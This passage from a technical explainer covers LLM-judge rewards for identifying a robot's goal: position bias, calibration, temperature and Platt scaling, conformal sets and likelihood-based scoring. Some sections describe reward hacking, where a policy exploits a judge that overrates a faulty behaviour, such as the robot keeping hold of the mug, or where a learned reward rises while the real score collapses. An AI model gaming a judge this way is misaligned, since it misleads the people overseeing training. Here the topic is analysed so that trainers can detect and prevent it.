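| None | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PriDe | 9.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| One order and its reverse | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then the reversed pair | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe made the changing answers less concentrated on the favoured letters, but almost as many answers still changed with the option order. A single prior therefore doesn't explain the whole effect, since dividing by it would then have made nearly all the answers agree. The reversed pair removed about a third of the changes, partly by giving the same wrong answer every time.

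### What the bias does to training

This example compares the unfinished mug attempt with one in which the robot stays at its dock, using the same option order for both. The idle attempt contains no evidence, so its content probabilities are all 0.25 and the judge's output equals the label prior. The true instruction gets a probability of 0.40 at A and 0.10 at D. In a group of two, the unfinished attempt's advantage is its reward minus the idle attempt's.

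| Reward | No bias | True instruction at A | True instruction at D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Log probability | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Log-odds against "wash the red mug" | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The 0.75 assumes that an unbiased judge guesses on the idle attempt. The right-or-wrong reward gives the robot nothing to learn from, because the judge is right about both attempts when the correct goal is at A and wrong about both when it is at D. The probability reward still ranks the attempts correctly here, but its size depends on the letter, and only the log-odds reward is unaffected.

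This follows from PriDe's formula. For the true instruction g* and one fixed alternative g′,

log q(g*) − log q(g′) = [log c(g*) − log c(g′)] + [log prior(letter of g*) − log prior(letter of g′)]

The second bracket doesn't depend on what the robot did, so it adds the same constant to every attempt at the instruction, and subtracting the group's mean reward removes it. With the probability reward, the priors also appear in the denominator, where they multiply content probabilities that differ between attempts, so subtracting a mean can't remove them. The log probability has the same denominator, so subtracting the mean removes only part of the priors' effect.

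The cancellation works only if every attempt in the group has the same list, the same order and the same alternative. A log-odds reward against the strongest alternative fails this condition if that alternative changes between attempts. The label prior also has to be the same for every attempt, and Ok and colleagues' results suggest this is only roughly true.

A fixed order can even make the probability reward higher for the worse of two attempts. Suppose the true instruction is option B. The first attempt gives B a content probability of 0.50 and A the other 0.50. The second gives B 0.45 and D 0.55. Because the judge underweights whatever is at D, its output probability for B is 0.43 on the first attempt and 0.71 on the second. Training would then push the robot towards behaviour that resembles the instruction at D.

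If the program compares attempts at different instructions, training instead favours what the robot does under instructions at the favoured letters. An idle robot earns 0.40 when its instruction is always at A and 0.10 when it is always at D. Against the overall average of 0.25, staying at the dock has an advantage of +0.15 in the first case and −0.15 in the second. Training therefore tends to reinforce whatever the robot does under the instruction at A, including mistakes. Since one policy carries out all the instructions, those habits can spread to the others.

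Randomising the order turns this systematic bias into noise, and the amount of noise depends on whether the attempts share a rotation. If each attempt gets its own rotation, the idle attempt gets a higher reward than the unfinished one in 4 of the 16 possible combinations. The unfinished attempt, which is the better of the two, always gets the higher reward in this example if both have the same rotation. The order, like the list of alternatives, should therefore stay the same within a group and change between groups. Over many groups, this gives the same average difference in the probability reward as full rotation, with a quarter of the judge calls.

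The program should shuffle the options, even when a language model writes the alternatives. According to *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models that write multiple-choice questions place the correct answer unevenly. Llama models often put it at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended towards B, and nearly all the models underused D. When the letters were removed, the models put the correct answer first more often. If the writer and the judge both favoured A, the robot would earn high rewards without doing anything to make its goal clear.

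### Errors that remain after correction

Correcting for order can't make up for evidence the judge didn't use. If the judge misses the line in which the robot lowers the mug into the sink, its content probabilities for the sink and the cupboard will be equal, and neither PriDe nor any amount of averaging will change that. The survey of reward modelling describes training that rewards judges for verdicts that are both correct and consistent across orders. Rewarding consistency alone wouldn't be enough, because a judge could be perfectly consistent by always choosing the shortest instruction.

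The effect of order can also depend on what the options say. A judge might distinguish "put the red mug in the sink" from "wash the red mug" only when the two are next to each other, or might favour whichever of two similar instructions comes first. These effects depend on which instruction is in which position, so dividing by a single prior for each letter can't remove them. Rotating the options doesn't fully remove them either, because two neighbouring instructions stay neighbours in three of the four rotations. Averaging over all 24 orders gives each order equal weight, so the result no longer depends on the order, but it still combines orders in which the judge distinguishes the instructions well with orders in which it doesn't.

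A trainer can look for such interactions by showing the judge 50 trajectories in all 24 orders, which takes 1,200 calls. If q(g*) divided by the prior still varies widely across orders for the same trajectory, the letters alone don't explain the bias. The trainer can then check which pairs of instructions cause the variation, and either reword them or use a stronger judge.

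## Can the judge's confidence be trusted as a number?

Suppose the program has removed the label bias, and the judge gives "put the red mug in the sink" a probability of 0.80. The judge is calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it gives 0.80, about 60% of the time when it gives 0.60, and so on. As *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) points out, calibration describes groups of predictions, so a calibrated judge can still be wrong about a particular attempt.

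### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, a trainer groups the judge's answers by probability and counts how many in each group are right. Here is an invented example with 100 trajectories:

| Probability of the chosen instruction | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

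A reliability diagram plots the share of answers that are correct against the judge's probability. A calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal, but this judge's lie below it, which means the judge is overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers: 0.50 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.13.

A judge can have a low ECE without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, note that a predictor that always states the average success rate has an ECE of 0. In the example, that would be a judge that gives 0.66 every time. Proper scoring rules reveal this weakness because they reward telling right answers from wrong ones as well as calibration. They give the best average score to a judge that reports the true probabilities. Two such rules are the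 Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and the log loss, which is the average of −log of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both. AUROC measures only ranking, as the chance that a right answer has a higher probability than a wrong one, with ties counted as half.

| Judge | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
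|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 0.13 | 0.219 | 0.674 | 0.68 |
| Always 0.66 | 0 | 0.224 | 0.641 | 0.50 |
| Corrected to 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.587 | 0.68 |

The first judge scores better than the constant one on the Brier score but worse on log loss, which penalises confident mistakes more. The log reward is just as sensitive to these mistakes, since its average is log K minus the log loss on the true instruction.

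Most studies calculate ECE from the most probable option alone, but the reward uses q(g*) even when the judge gives another instruction a higher probability. Porcedda (2026) raises the same objection to existing tests in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* and offers a set of true-or-false questions whose exact probabilities are known. A trainer can build similar questions about goals. If scripted robots told to "bring a mug" choose at random between a red one and a blue one, a judge that sees a robot bring the red mug should give "bring the red mug" a probability of 2/3, as calculated earlier.

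### Which rewards need calibrated probabilities

A simple form of overconfidence multiplies all the judge's log-odds by the same factor. With a factor of 2, a judge that should give two instructions 0.80 and 0.20 gives them 0.94 and 0.06. The right-or-wrong reward doesn't change, because the same instruction still ranks first. Every attempt's log-odds reward against a fixed alternative doubles, but GRPO cancels the doubling when it divides by the standard deviation.

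The probability and log rewards do change, and with more than two options even the ranking of the attempts can change. Suppose the correct probabilities are 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05 for one attempt and 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20 for another, with the true instruction first. Doubling the log-odds raises q(g*) from 0.45 to 0.49 for the first attempt and from 0.40 to 0.57 for the second, so the second attempt now earns more.

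A threshold also depends on the scale of the judge's probabilities. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for fixed options instead of text. One task was to find unfair clauses in terms of service, scored by F1, which combines the share of unfair clauses found with the share of flagged clauses that were unfair. A threshold of 0.5 gave an F1 of 0.50, and thresholds chosen on 1,000 labelled examples raised it to 0.75. Calibration matters for the same reason when a program compares rewards across instructions or adds them to a success reward.

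Calibrated answers can also be useless for training. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Jev score every action of an agent in a simulated household after seeing the whole trajectory. When they asked whether the task would succeed, Jev scored actions that achieved a subgoal only 0.05 higher than actions that did nothing. A well-calibrated judge should do this, because all the actions in one trajectory share the same outcome. When they asked whether each action had helped, the difference was 0.36, and agents trained on these scores completed 82.9% of tasks instead of 69.3%.

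### Four ways to obtain a confidence

| Method | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the option's letter | Access to token probabilities | Sensitive to format and labels |
| Stated percentage | Text output only | The number may follow habits of phrasing |
| Agreement among samples | Several calls per attempt | Coarse, and a repeated mistake looks certain |
| Probability of the letter after written reasoning | Token probabilities and a longer output | Usually close to 0 or 1 |

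A stated percentage is generated text, and according to *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), it may reflect patterns in the training data, the wording of the prompt or the fluency of the preceding reasoning. A program with access to token probabilities can get a finer number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that starts the confidence with "0." and averages over the ten possible next digits, weighted by their probabilities. Each digit counts as the midpoint of its range, so 8 counts as 0.85. If the model gives the digit 8 a probability of 60% and the digit 6 a probability of 40%, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.77.

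Agreement among ten samples can only take values in steps of 0.1. If the true instruction never appears in ten answers, the judge's probability of choosing it could still be as high as 26%, at a 95% confidence level. More samples narrow this range, but they don't correct for a judge that misses the same line of the log every time, because its answers can agree and still be wrong.

Studies disagree about which method is best calibrated. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) cites Katherine Tian and colleagues (2023), who found that the stated confidence of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and two early Claude models was often better calibrated than probabilities estimated from repeated samples, sometimes halving the error. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites Ni and colleagues, who favoured token probabilities for less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues, who favoured agreement among samples. It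 also shows that how researchers measure confidence can change which method looks better, even for the same answers. A trainer should therefore compare the methods on trajectories from the actual task.

When the judge reasons first, the full probability of a letter is an average over the possible pieces of reasoning r about trajectory τ:

P(letter | τ) = Σ_r P(r | τ) × P(letter | τ, r)

The program usually samples one r and reads only the last factor, which is nearly 0 or 1 once the reasoning has named an answer. Suppose that in 60% of samples the judge's reasoning concludes that the goal was C, and the judge then gives C a probability of 0.99. In the other samples it gives C 0.01. The average is 0.60, but any single sample gives either 0.99 or 0.01. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) similarly concludes that in reasoning models the answer token captures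 only a small part of the uncertainty.

Asking the judge for its confidence before it reasons doesn't solve this, because that gives the chance that the judge will choose correctly, which *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes from the chance that a particular answer is right. A trainer could use the judge's chance of success to find records that are hard to judge, but not as the probability of any one instruction. Evidence on stated confidence is mixed. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* finds that models learn to inflate their confidence as they reason, while Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, reports that reasoning models give more nuanced estimates.

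### From good calibration to lost calibration

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. These were pretrained models, which had learned only to predict text. The largest were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt. Replacing an option with "none of the above" reduced accuracy and calibration, which is another reason to be careful with a "none of these" option.

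Later stages of training can damage calibration. *JEV versus LLMs* cites OpenAI's result that GPT-4's ECE on part of MMLU rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. Rewarding the model for right answers can cause this. Suppose answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the model chooses A with probability π. A reward of 1 for each right answer averages 0.6π + 0.4(1 − π), which is highest when π = 1. The model is therefore trained to always choose A, and its probability for A no longer reflects the 40% chance that B is right. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that overconfidence is a structural consequence of such training. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that ranking can also deteriorate. During GRPO, the models' confidence became worse at separating their right answers from their wrong ones, even as accuracy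 rose.

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes Anthropic's method for training a harmless assistant with feedback from a model, an early use of multiple-choice probabilities as a training signal. For each of 182,831 pairs of responses, a feedback model was given the conversation, the two responses labelled A and B, and a written principle, such as a request to pick the less harmful response. Its probabilities for A and B, rescaled to sum to 1, were the training targets for a preference model, which later supplied the reward. These probabilities were fairly well calibrated, and using them worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1.

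Having the judge reason before answering made its probabilities less useful, because it pushed them close to 0 or 1 and the assistant learned to give more extreme responses. Clamping the probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and 40% to 60% worked better. But clamping doesn't recover the judge's uncertainty. If nearly every probability is 0.01 or 0.99, nearly every clamped value is 0.40 or 0.60, which shows only which response the judge preferred. Clamping does reduce the difference between the two responses' scores that the preference model is trained to produce. In a standard preference model, this difference is the log-odds, so it falls from 4.6 for a target of 0.99 to 0.4 for a target of 0.60.

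Clamping may do even less for goal identification. Suppose the judge reasons first, and q(g*) is either 0.01 or 0.99 for every attempt in a group. Clamping changes the probability rewards to 0.40 and 0.60, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are unchanged. Clamping weakens the update only if the algorithm skips that division.

### Calibration of recent models and judges

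Deußer and colleagues compared Jev with two open models, whose option probabilities they read directly, with reasoning switched off.

| ECE | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers from 22 multiple-choice datasets | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| Average over 33 datasets, including yes-or-no questions | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.184 |
| Choosing actions in a household game | 0.247 | 0.388 | 0.647 |

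Gemma's average top probability on the multiple-choice questions was 0.94, but it was right only 73% of the time. Jev's overall ECE was low, but it was 0.279 on a noisy set of emotion labels, compared with 0.005 on school science questions. The household game asked the models to choose the next action rather than identify a goal, and some of the error came from comparing them with an expert program that searches in a fixed order. Still, good calibration on single questions didn't carry over to long records of events, which a judge of goals has to read.

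Moore found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. In Deußer and colleagues' experiment, Jev's ECE was highest on the datasets where its accuracy was lowest (a rank correlation of −0.83), although Kadavath and colleagues found no such pattern within their main benchmark. If difficulty has the same effect on goal identification, a judge will be most overconfident when the alternatives closely resemble the true instruction.

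*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges of other models' work are also overconfident. Agnihotri and Kapoor built a judge from Qwen3.8-27B, and only 74% of the programming answers to which it gave a probability above 0.9 were correct. They attribute this to missing evidence, because a model that reads code without running it can't see every failure. A judge of goals has the same problem when the record leaves out a decisive event. Research that uses judges often relies on their confidence without checking it, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out, even though the usual metrics need only a confidence and a verdict for each answer.

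### Repairs and the labels they need

| Repair | What it changes | Labelled trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging samples | Combines several pieces of reasoning | None |
| Clamping | Limits extreme probabilities | None, or a few to choose the limits |
| Temperature scaling | Divides all log-odds by one number | About 100 |
| Platt scaling | Multiplies log-odds by one number and adds another | About 100 |
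| Linear probe | Estimates confidence from the judge's internal activations | A training set, and access to the model |
| Conformal prediction | Returns a set of plausible instructions | About 100, from the current policy |

Temperature scaling replaces each q(g) with q(g)^(1/T) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 become 0.65, 0.17, 0.12 and 0.07. The trainer chooses the T that minimises log loss on the labelled trajectories. The judge's choice stays the same, so temperature scaling can't correct a wrong answer. Kadavath and colleagues found that, on several tests, it restored fairly good calibration after preference training. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) combines temperature scaling with a correction for label bias.

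Platt scaling can also correct a judge whose probabilities for "yes" are too high. It replaces a probability p with σ(a × logit(p) + b), where logit(p) is the log-odds and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. Agnihotri and Kapoor compared their judge, which has an output layer trained for decisions, with a judge that reads letter probabilities from the same underlying model. They fitted a and b for each on 1,024 labelled answers to mathematics problems. A probability of 0.80 became 0.71 for the first judge and 0.55 for the second. For goal identification, the fitting data has to include every candidate for each trajectory, marked as true or false. If it included only the true ones, every label would be "true" and the fit would push all probabilities towards 1.

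These fits don't always transfer. Agnihotri and Kapoor's mathematics fit reduced their own judge's ECE in all four other subjects but increased the other judge's in all four, for example from 0.20 to 0.30 on following instructions. For goal identification, the trainer should recheck the fit whenever the type of alternatives or the length of the list changes.

A hundred labels are enough to fit two parameters, but not to measure ECE well. If a perfectly calibrated judge gives 0.80 to ten trajectories, the share it gets right will differ from 0.80 by about 0.10 on average, just by chance. With ten such groups, the judge's measured ECE would therefore be about 0.10, even though its calibration is perfect.

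*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trains a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the judge's internal activations, to minimise the Brier score. The probe gave better-calibrated confidence than the alternatives for several reasoning judges and did not require sampling the judge repeatedly.

Conformal prediction lets the judge abstain. The trainer sorts the values of q(g*) for 99 labelled trajectories and takes the tenth lowest as a threshold. For a new trajectory, the program keeps the set of instructions whose probability is at least the threshold. If the new trajectory comes from the same distribution as the labelled ones, this set contains the true instruction at least 90% of the time, even if the judge is poorly calibrated. For example, with a threshold of 0.22, the set for the finished mug attempt contains only the sink instruction, which has probability 0.70, because washing has only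 0.20. The set for the unfinished attempt contains both, at 0.40 and 0.30, and the set for the idle one contains all four instructions.

The program could then reward only sets that contain the true instruction and nothing else. If it ignores larger sets, idle attempts have no effect on the policy, whereas the probability reward would have discouraged them. Deußer and colleagues measured a simpler kind of abstention, in which they kept only the half of Jev's answers with the highest confidence. Jev's accuracy at sorting bank customers' requests rose from 80% to 96%.

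### When the policy changes

All these repairs are based on the trajectories in the labelled set. Training changes which trajectories the agent produces, favouring high-scoring ones, including those the judge overrates. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) shows an extreme case with a learned reward model for Atari games. When a new agent trained against a frozen copy of the model, the predicted reward kept rising while the actual game score collapsed.

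The same thing can happen to a calibrated judge of goals. Suppose the judge gives 0.90 both when the robot puts the red mug in the sink and when it holds the mug over the sink and then leaves with it. In the labelled set, 10% of these attempts are of the second kind, so 0.90 matches the success rate. But letting go of the mug sometimes tips it over and lowers the score, so training favours holding on to it. Once the second kind makes up a share h of these attempts, the success rate is 1 − h and the judge is overconfident by h − 0.10. At h = 0.80, the gap is 0.70, even though the judge hasn't changed.

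The training program can't detect this error from the instructions it gave. It knows g* for every attempt, so it can check how often the judge picks the right instruction. But if only robots told to use the sink hold a mug over it, the judge's pick will always be right, and its confidence of 0.90 will look too low against an accuracy of 1.00. Finding the error requires a separate check of whether the robot succeeded. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues more generally that such failures are hard to detect without labelled data from the behaviour the policy is exploring.

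Agnihotri and Kapoor tracked judges' calibration on the policy's own outputs during training and found no earlier study that had done so. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, and the reward was a judge's probability that the answer was correct. They compared the two judges' probabilities with an answer key that neither judge saw. The first two runs used problems of mixed difficulty, and the third used problems that the model mostly failed.

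| | Their judge, mixed problems | Letter-probability judge, mixed problems | Their judge, hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.11 |
| Average reward compared with actual accuracy | 0.04 to 0.06 too low | 0.09 to 0.13 too low | 0.11 too high |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 | 0.89 |

In the first run, the gap stayed almost constant for all 100 training steps, so the model didn't learn to exploit the judge. In the third run, the average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The share of wrong answers judged correct stayed at 9–10%, which suggests that the harder problems, not the training, caused the overconfidence. The better-calibrated judge produced a model that was more accurate on mixed problems (76.8% against 75.5%), but the difference was within the noise. One reason for the small difference is that in 57% of groups the eight answers were all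 right or all wrong, which left little to rank.

This is the most direct evidence available, but it comes from short runs with one random seed each and a judge about 15 times larger than the model it trained. A model also has fewer ways to mislead a judge in a mathematics answer than in a long trajectory.

Periodic relabelling would catch some of these problems. For example, every few hundred updates, the trainer could run the success check on 100 recent attempts and refit the temperature or the Platt parameters. This corrects a judge that has become generally too confident, and it reveals common failures. It can miss rare ones, because a behaviour that occurs in 1% of attempts has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample.

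Refitting the probabilities also can't separate behaviours that the judge scores alike. In the mug example with h = 0.80, refitting would lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.20 for both kinds of attempt. The robot would still have no reason to let go of the mug, and subtracting the group's mean would remove the remaining 0.20. If the judge gave a slightly higher score to the robot that held on to the mug, that robot would still score higher after refitting.

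Changing the order requires changing the judge. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains a reward model every few updates, giving more weight to old examples that resemble the current policy's behaviour. This clearly improved results on summarisation and chat. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts a reward model to the current policy's responses during training and reports faster learning. Reweighting old examples can't teach the judge about a behaviour that none of them contains, but new labels can if the policy still produces both behaviours and the record shows whether the gripper opened.

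## Is it better to ask the judge or to compare likelihoods?

Option order and letters distort the judge's answer because the judge sees all the instructions in one list. Likelihood-based contrastive scoring instead computes a score for each instruction separately and compares the scores. The score can be the probability of the instruction's text, of the agent's actions, or of the word "True".

### Three ways to score instructions separately

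In the first method, the prompt contains the record and ends with "The robot's instruction was:". The program appends each candidate in turn and reads the probability of its text. If instruction g consists of the tokens i₁, …, i_N, its score is

s(g) = log P(g | τ) = Σₙ log P(iₙ | τ, i₁, …, iₙ₋₁)

Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum gives probabilities for the K candidates:

q(g) = exp(s(g)) / Σ exp(s(g′))

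Probabilities computed from likelihoods can replace the multiple-choice judge's probabilities in any of the reward formulas. The model doesn't generate any text, but computing them requires its probability for every token in a text supplied to it. An interface that returns only the most probable next tokens is enough for reading the probabilities of the answer letters, but not for computing likelihoods.

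The second method puts the instruction in the prompt, scores the robot's actions, and applies Bayes' rule:

log P(g | τ) = log P(g) + Σₜ log P(aₜ | hₜ, g) + constant

Here aₜ is the action at step t and hₜ is everything that happened before it. The environment's responses drop out because they depend on what the robot did, not on what someone told it to do. This is inverse planning with a language model in place of the planner. It needs the same access as the first method, but for the actions in the record. For the mug example, the model might give these illustrative probabilities:

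| Action | Red mug in sink | Wash red mug | Red mug in cupboard | Blue mug in sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives to the table | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Grasps the red mug | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Drives to the counter | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Lowers the mug into the sink | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Returns to the dock | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

With equal priors, multiplying down the columns and rescaling gives the true instruction a probability of 0.84. The same numbers give it a probability of 0.33 after the second action and 0.50 after the fourth, so the program can reward each step without querying the model again.

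The agent's own policy could also supply these probabilities. They would then be exact, and the average log reward would equal the mutual information between instruction and trajectory. But the reward would no longer depend on what the instructions mean, as in skill discovery.

The third method asks a yes-or-no question about each instruction, such as whether it is true that the robot was following it. Let u(g) be the probability of "True". If exactly one instruction is right and the judge's answers are independent, the probability that g is the right one is proportional to u(g) multiplied by 1 − u(g′) for every other candidate. That simplifies to the odds:

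q(g) ∝ u(g) / (1 − u(g))

The program only needs the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. If it can't access them, it can sample several answers instead.

| Attempt | u: red mug in sink | u: wash red mug | u: red mug in cupboard | u: blue mug in sink | q(g*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the red mug in the sink | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Stays at the dock | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
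| Puts both mugs in the sink | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.49 |

The individual answers contain information that q(g*) loses. The idle robot's 0.02 shows that no instruction fits, which a multiple-choice judge can indicate only if it has a "none of these" option. But only q(g*) falls when the robot also moves the blue mug.

### Likely wording and likely goals

Comparing likelihoods mixes the probability of a goal with the probability that someone would describe it in those words. Length is the simplest example, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. Three extra tokens with a probability of 0.5 each make an instruction eight times less probable. The usual remedy is to divide the log probability by the number of tokens, but this can favour long instructions that end predictably. "Wash the red mug with soap and water" may get a higher average than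 "wash the red mug" just because "water" is easy to predict after "soap and".

Common wording has a similar effect. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPT-3, when asked to name the most populous nation in North America, gives "Canada" a lower probability than "USA" but a higher one than "U.S. of A."

The underlying problem is called surface form competition. A language model spreads its probability over every possible text, so different wordings of the same idea compete for it. In one question, the best available answer for someone who wants to submerge himself in water is "whirlpool bath", but much of the probability goes to "bathtub", which is correct but isn't one of the options.

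Suppose the judge is 70% sure that the goal was to put the mug in the sink and 30% sure that it was to wash it. If the first instruction has five equally likely wordings and the second has only one, the listed texts get probabilities of 0.14 and 0.30, so comparing likelihoods picks the less likely goal. Removing paraphrases from the candidate set doesn't help, because wordings that aren't on the list still take a share of the goal's probability.

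### Removing the prior

Prior correction subtracts the score that an instruction gets without the trajectory:

gain(g) = log P(g | τ) − log P(g | no trajectory)

In this example, the rival instruction has the more common wording:

| | True instruction | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the trajectory | −12 | −10 |
| Score without it | −18 | −13 |
| Gain | 6 | 3 |

The uncorrected scores give the true instruction a probability of 0.12, and the gains give it 0.95. The trajectory made both texts more probable, but the true instruction gained more.

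The correction also works for the five wordings. If both goals are equally likely without the trajectory, the listed texts have prior probabilities of 0.10 and 0.50. Dividing 0.14 by 0.10 and 0.30 by 0.50 gives 1.4 and 0.6, which rescale to 0.70 and 0.30, the probabilities the judge actually assigns to the two goals. The correction is exact only if the trajectory doesn't change which wording is most likely.

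By Bayes' rule, the gain equals log P(τ | g) − log P(τ). The second term is the same for every candidate, so prior correction ranks instructions by how likely the trajectory is under each one, as if all the instructions were equally likely beforehand. This assumption is correct when the training program draws instructions uniformly.

An instruction's score without the trajectory depends on what the prompt contains in its place. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave erratic probabilities to text with no context, so they used a short phrase suited to the task as context, such as "? the answer is:". A judge of goals could keep its usual prompt but show only the starting scene instead of the trajectory. Subtracting that score would also remove whatever an instruction gains from naming objects in the room.

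Holtzman and colleagues compared the scores on 16 sets of questions. With the largest GPT-3 model, prior correction was the best method, or tied for best, on ten of them. These are five of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Questions | Uncorrected | Average per token | Prior-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
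| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a description) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

Dividing by prior probability may fail on ARC-Easy because many correct answers are stock phrases, so their high prior is useful evidence. It may fail on HellaSwag because many wrong endings are strange in themselves, and dividing by their low prior removes that evidence against them. The ARC-Easy problem shouldn't arise in goal identification when instructions are drawn uniformly, but the HellaSwag problem could if a program generates awkward alternatives.

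Whether prior correction affects training depends on the reward. Suppose an idle robot leaves the scores at −18 and −13. The uncorrected log-odds are −2 for the successful robot and −5 for the idle one, and the corrected log-odds are 3 and 0. The gap between the robots is 3 either way, so if the reward is the log-odds, subtracting the group's mean gives the same advantages. Correction changes the probability reward from 0.12 and 0.01 to 0.95 and 0.50. The uncorrected right-or-wrong reward is 0 for both robots, so it provides no training signal.

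Scoring actions avoids competition between wordings, because the program scores the same actions under every instruction. Holtzman and colleagues tested a similar reversal on COPA, where one question asks whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. In the usual direction, which scores the reason, GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. When they put each of these wordings first and scored "the bar closed", both got about −12. The reversal raised the accuracy of a 1.6-billion-parameter GPT-2 model from 69.0% to 73.0%. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, possibly because the reversed sentences were less natural.

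### Instruction likelihood for robots

In *FoMo rewards*, Lubana, Brehmer and colleagues (2023) proposed using the probability of an instruction's text as a reward for robots. An existing vision model turns each camera frame into a list of numbers, and a small network converts these lists into inputs for a language model. The language model is then prompted for the instruction behind the trajectory, and the reward is the log-probability it assigns to the true one. The team chose a language model partly because models such as CLIP tend to recognise the things in an image but not the relations between them, and can hardly distinguish "do A then B" from "do B then A".

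They trained only the interface, on about 270,000 trajectories from a program that performed seven kinds of simulated tabletop task. They compared three training objectives:

- **Maximum likelihood** raises the probability of the true instruction given a correct trajectory.
- **Contrastive training** also lowers its probability given a bad trajectory, which is either the correct one in reverse or a single frame repeated to the same length.
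- **Success detection** combines maximum likelihood with a "True" or "False" answer about whether the trajectory carries out the instruction.

The last two are meant to stop the interface from predicting the task from the trajectory's length. To test the reward, Lubana and colleagues altered correct trajectories and scored the original instruction. The table gives average log-probabilities, so higher is better.

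| Task and training | Correct | Reversed | One frame repeated | One frame replaced | Different trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put object in container, maximum likelihood | −4.56 | −5.72 | −7.16 | −15.21 | −37.85 |
| Put object in container, contrastive | −6.55 | −32.30 | −19.33 | −19.21 | −34.81 |
| Put object in container, success detection | −6.84 | −9.44 | −8.58 | −13.06 | −35.60 |
| Move object through two containers and back, contrastive | −9.71 | −9.83 | −10.08 | −43.20 | −94.69 |
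| Rotate object, contrastive | −4.65 | −4.61 | −4.68 | −10.26 | −33.98 |

Contrastive training appears to work much better on reversed and repeated trajectories, but it used those same alterations as its bad examples, so the results don't show that it would detect other kinds of failure. Even after training on these alterations, the model barely distinguished them from correct trajectories in two tasks. For rotation, a robot that did nothing would receive almost as much reward as one that turned the object correctly.

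A second test kept the trajectory and changed the instruction, which is closer to goal identification. These are the results with contrastive training:

| Task | True instruction | Objects changed | Colours changed | Textures changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put object in container | −6.53 | −18.54 | −10.47 | −25.18 | −42.91 |
| Put one patterned object into another | −3.10 | −3.10 | −8.08 | −24.15 | −27.66 |
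| Rotate object | −4.66 | −4.67 | −6.64 | −12.43 | −20.00 |

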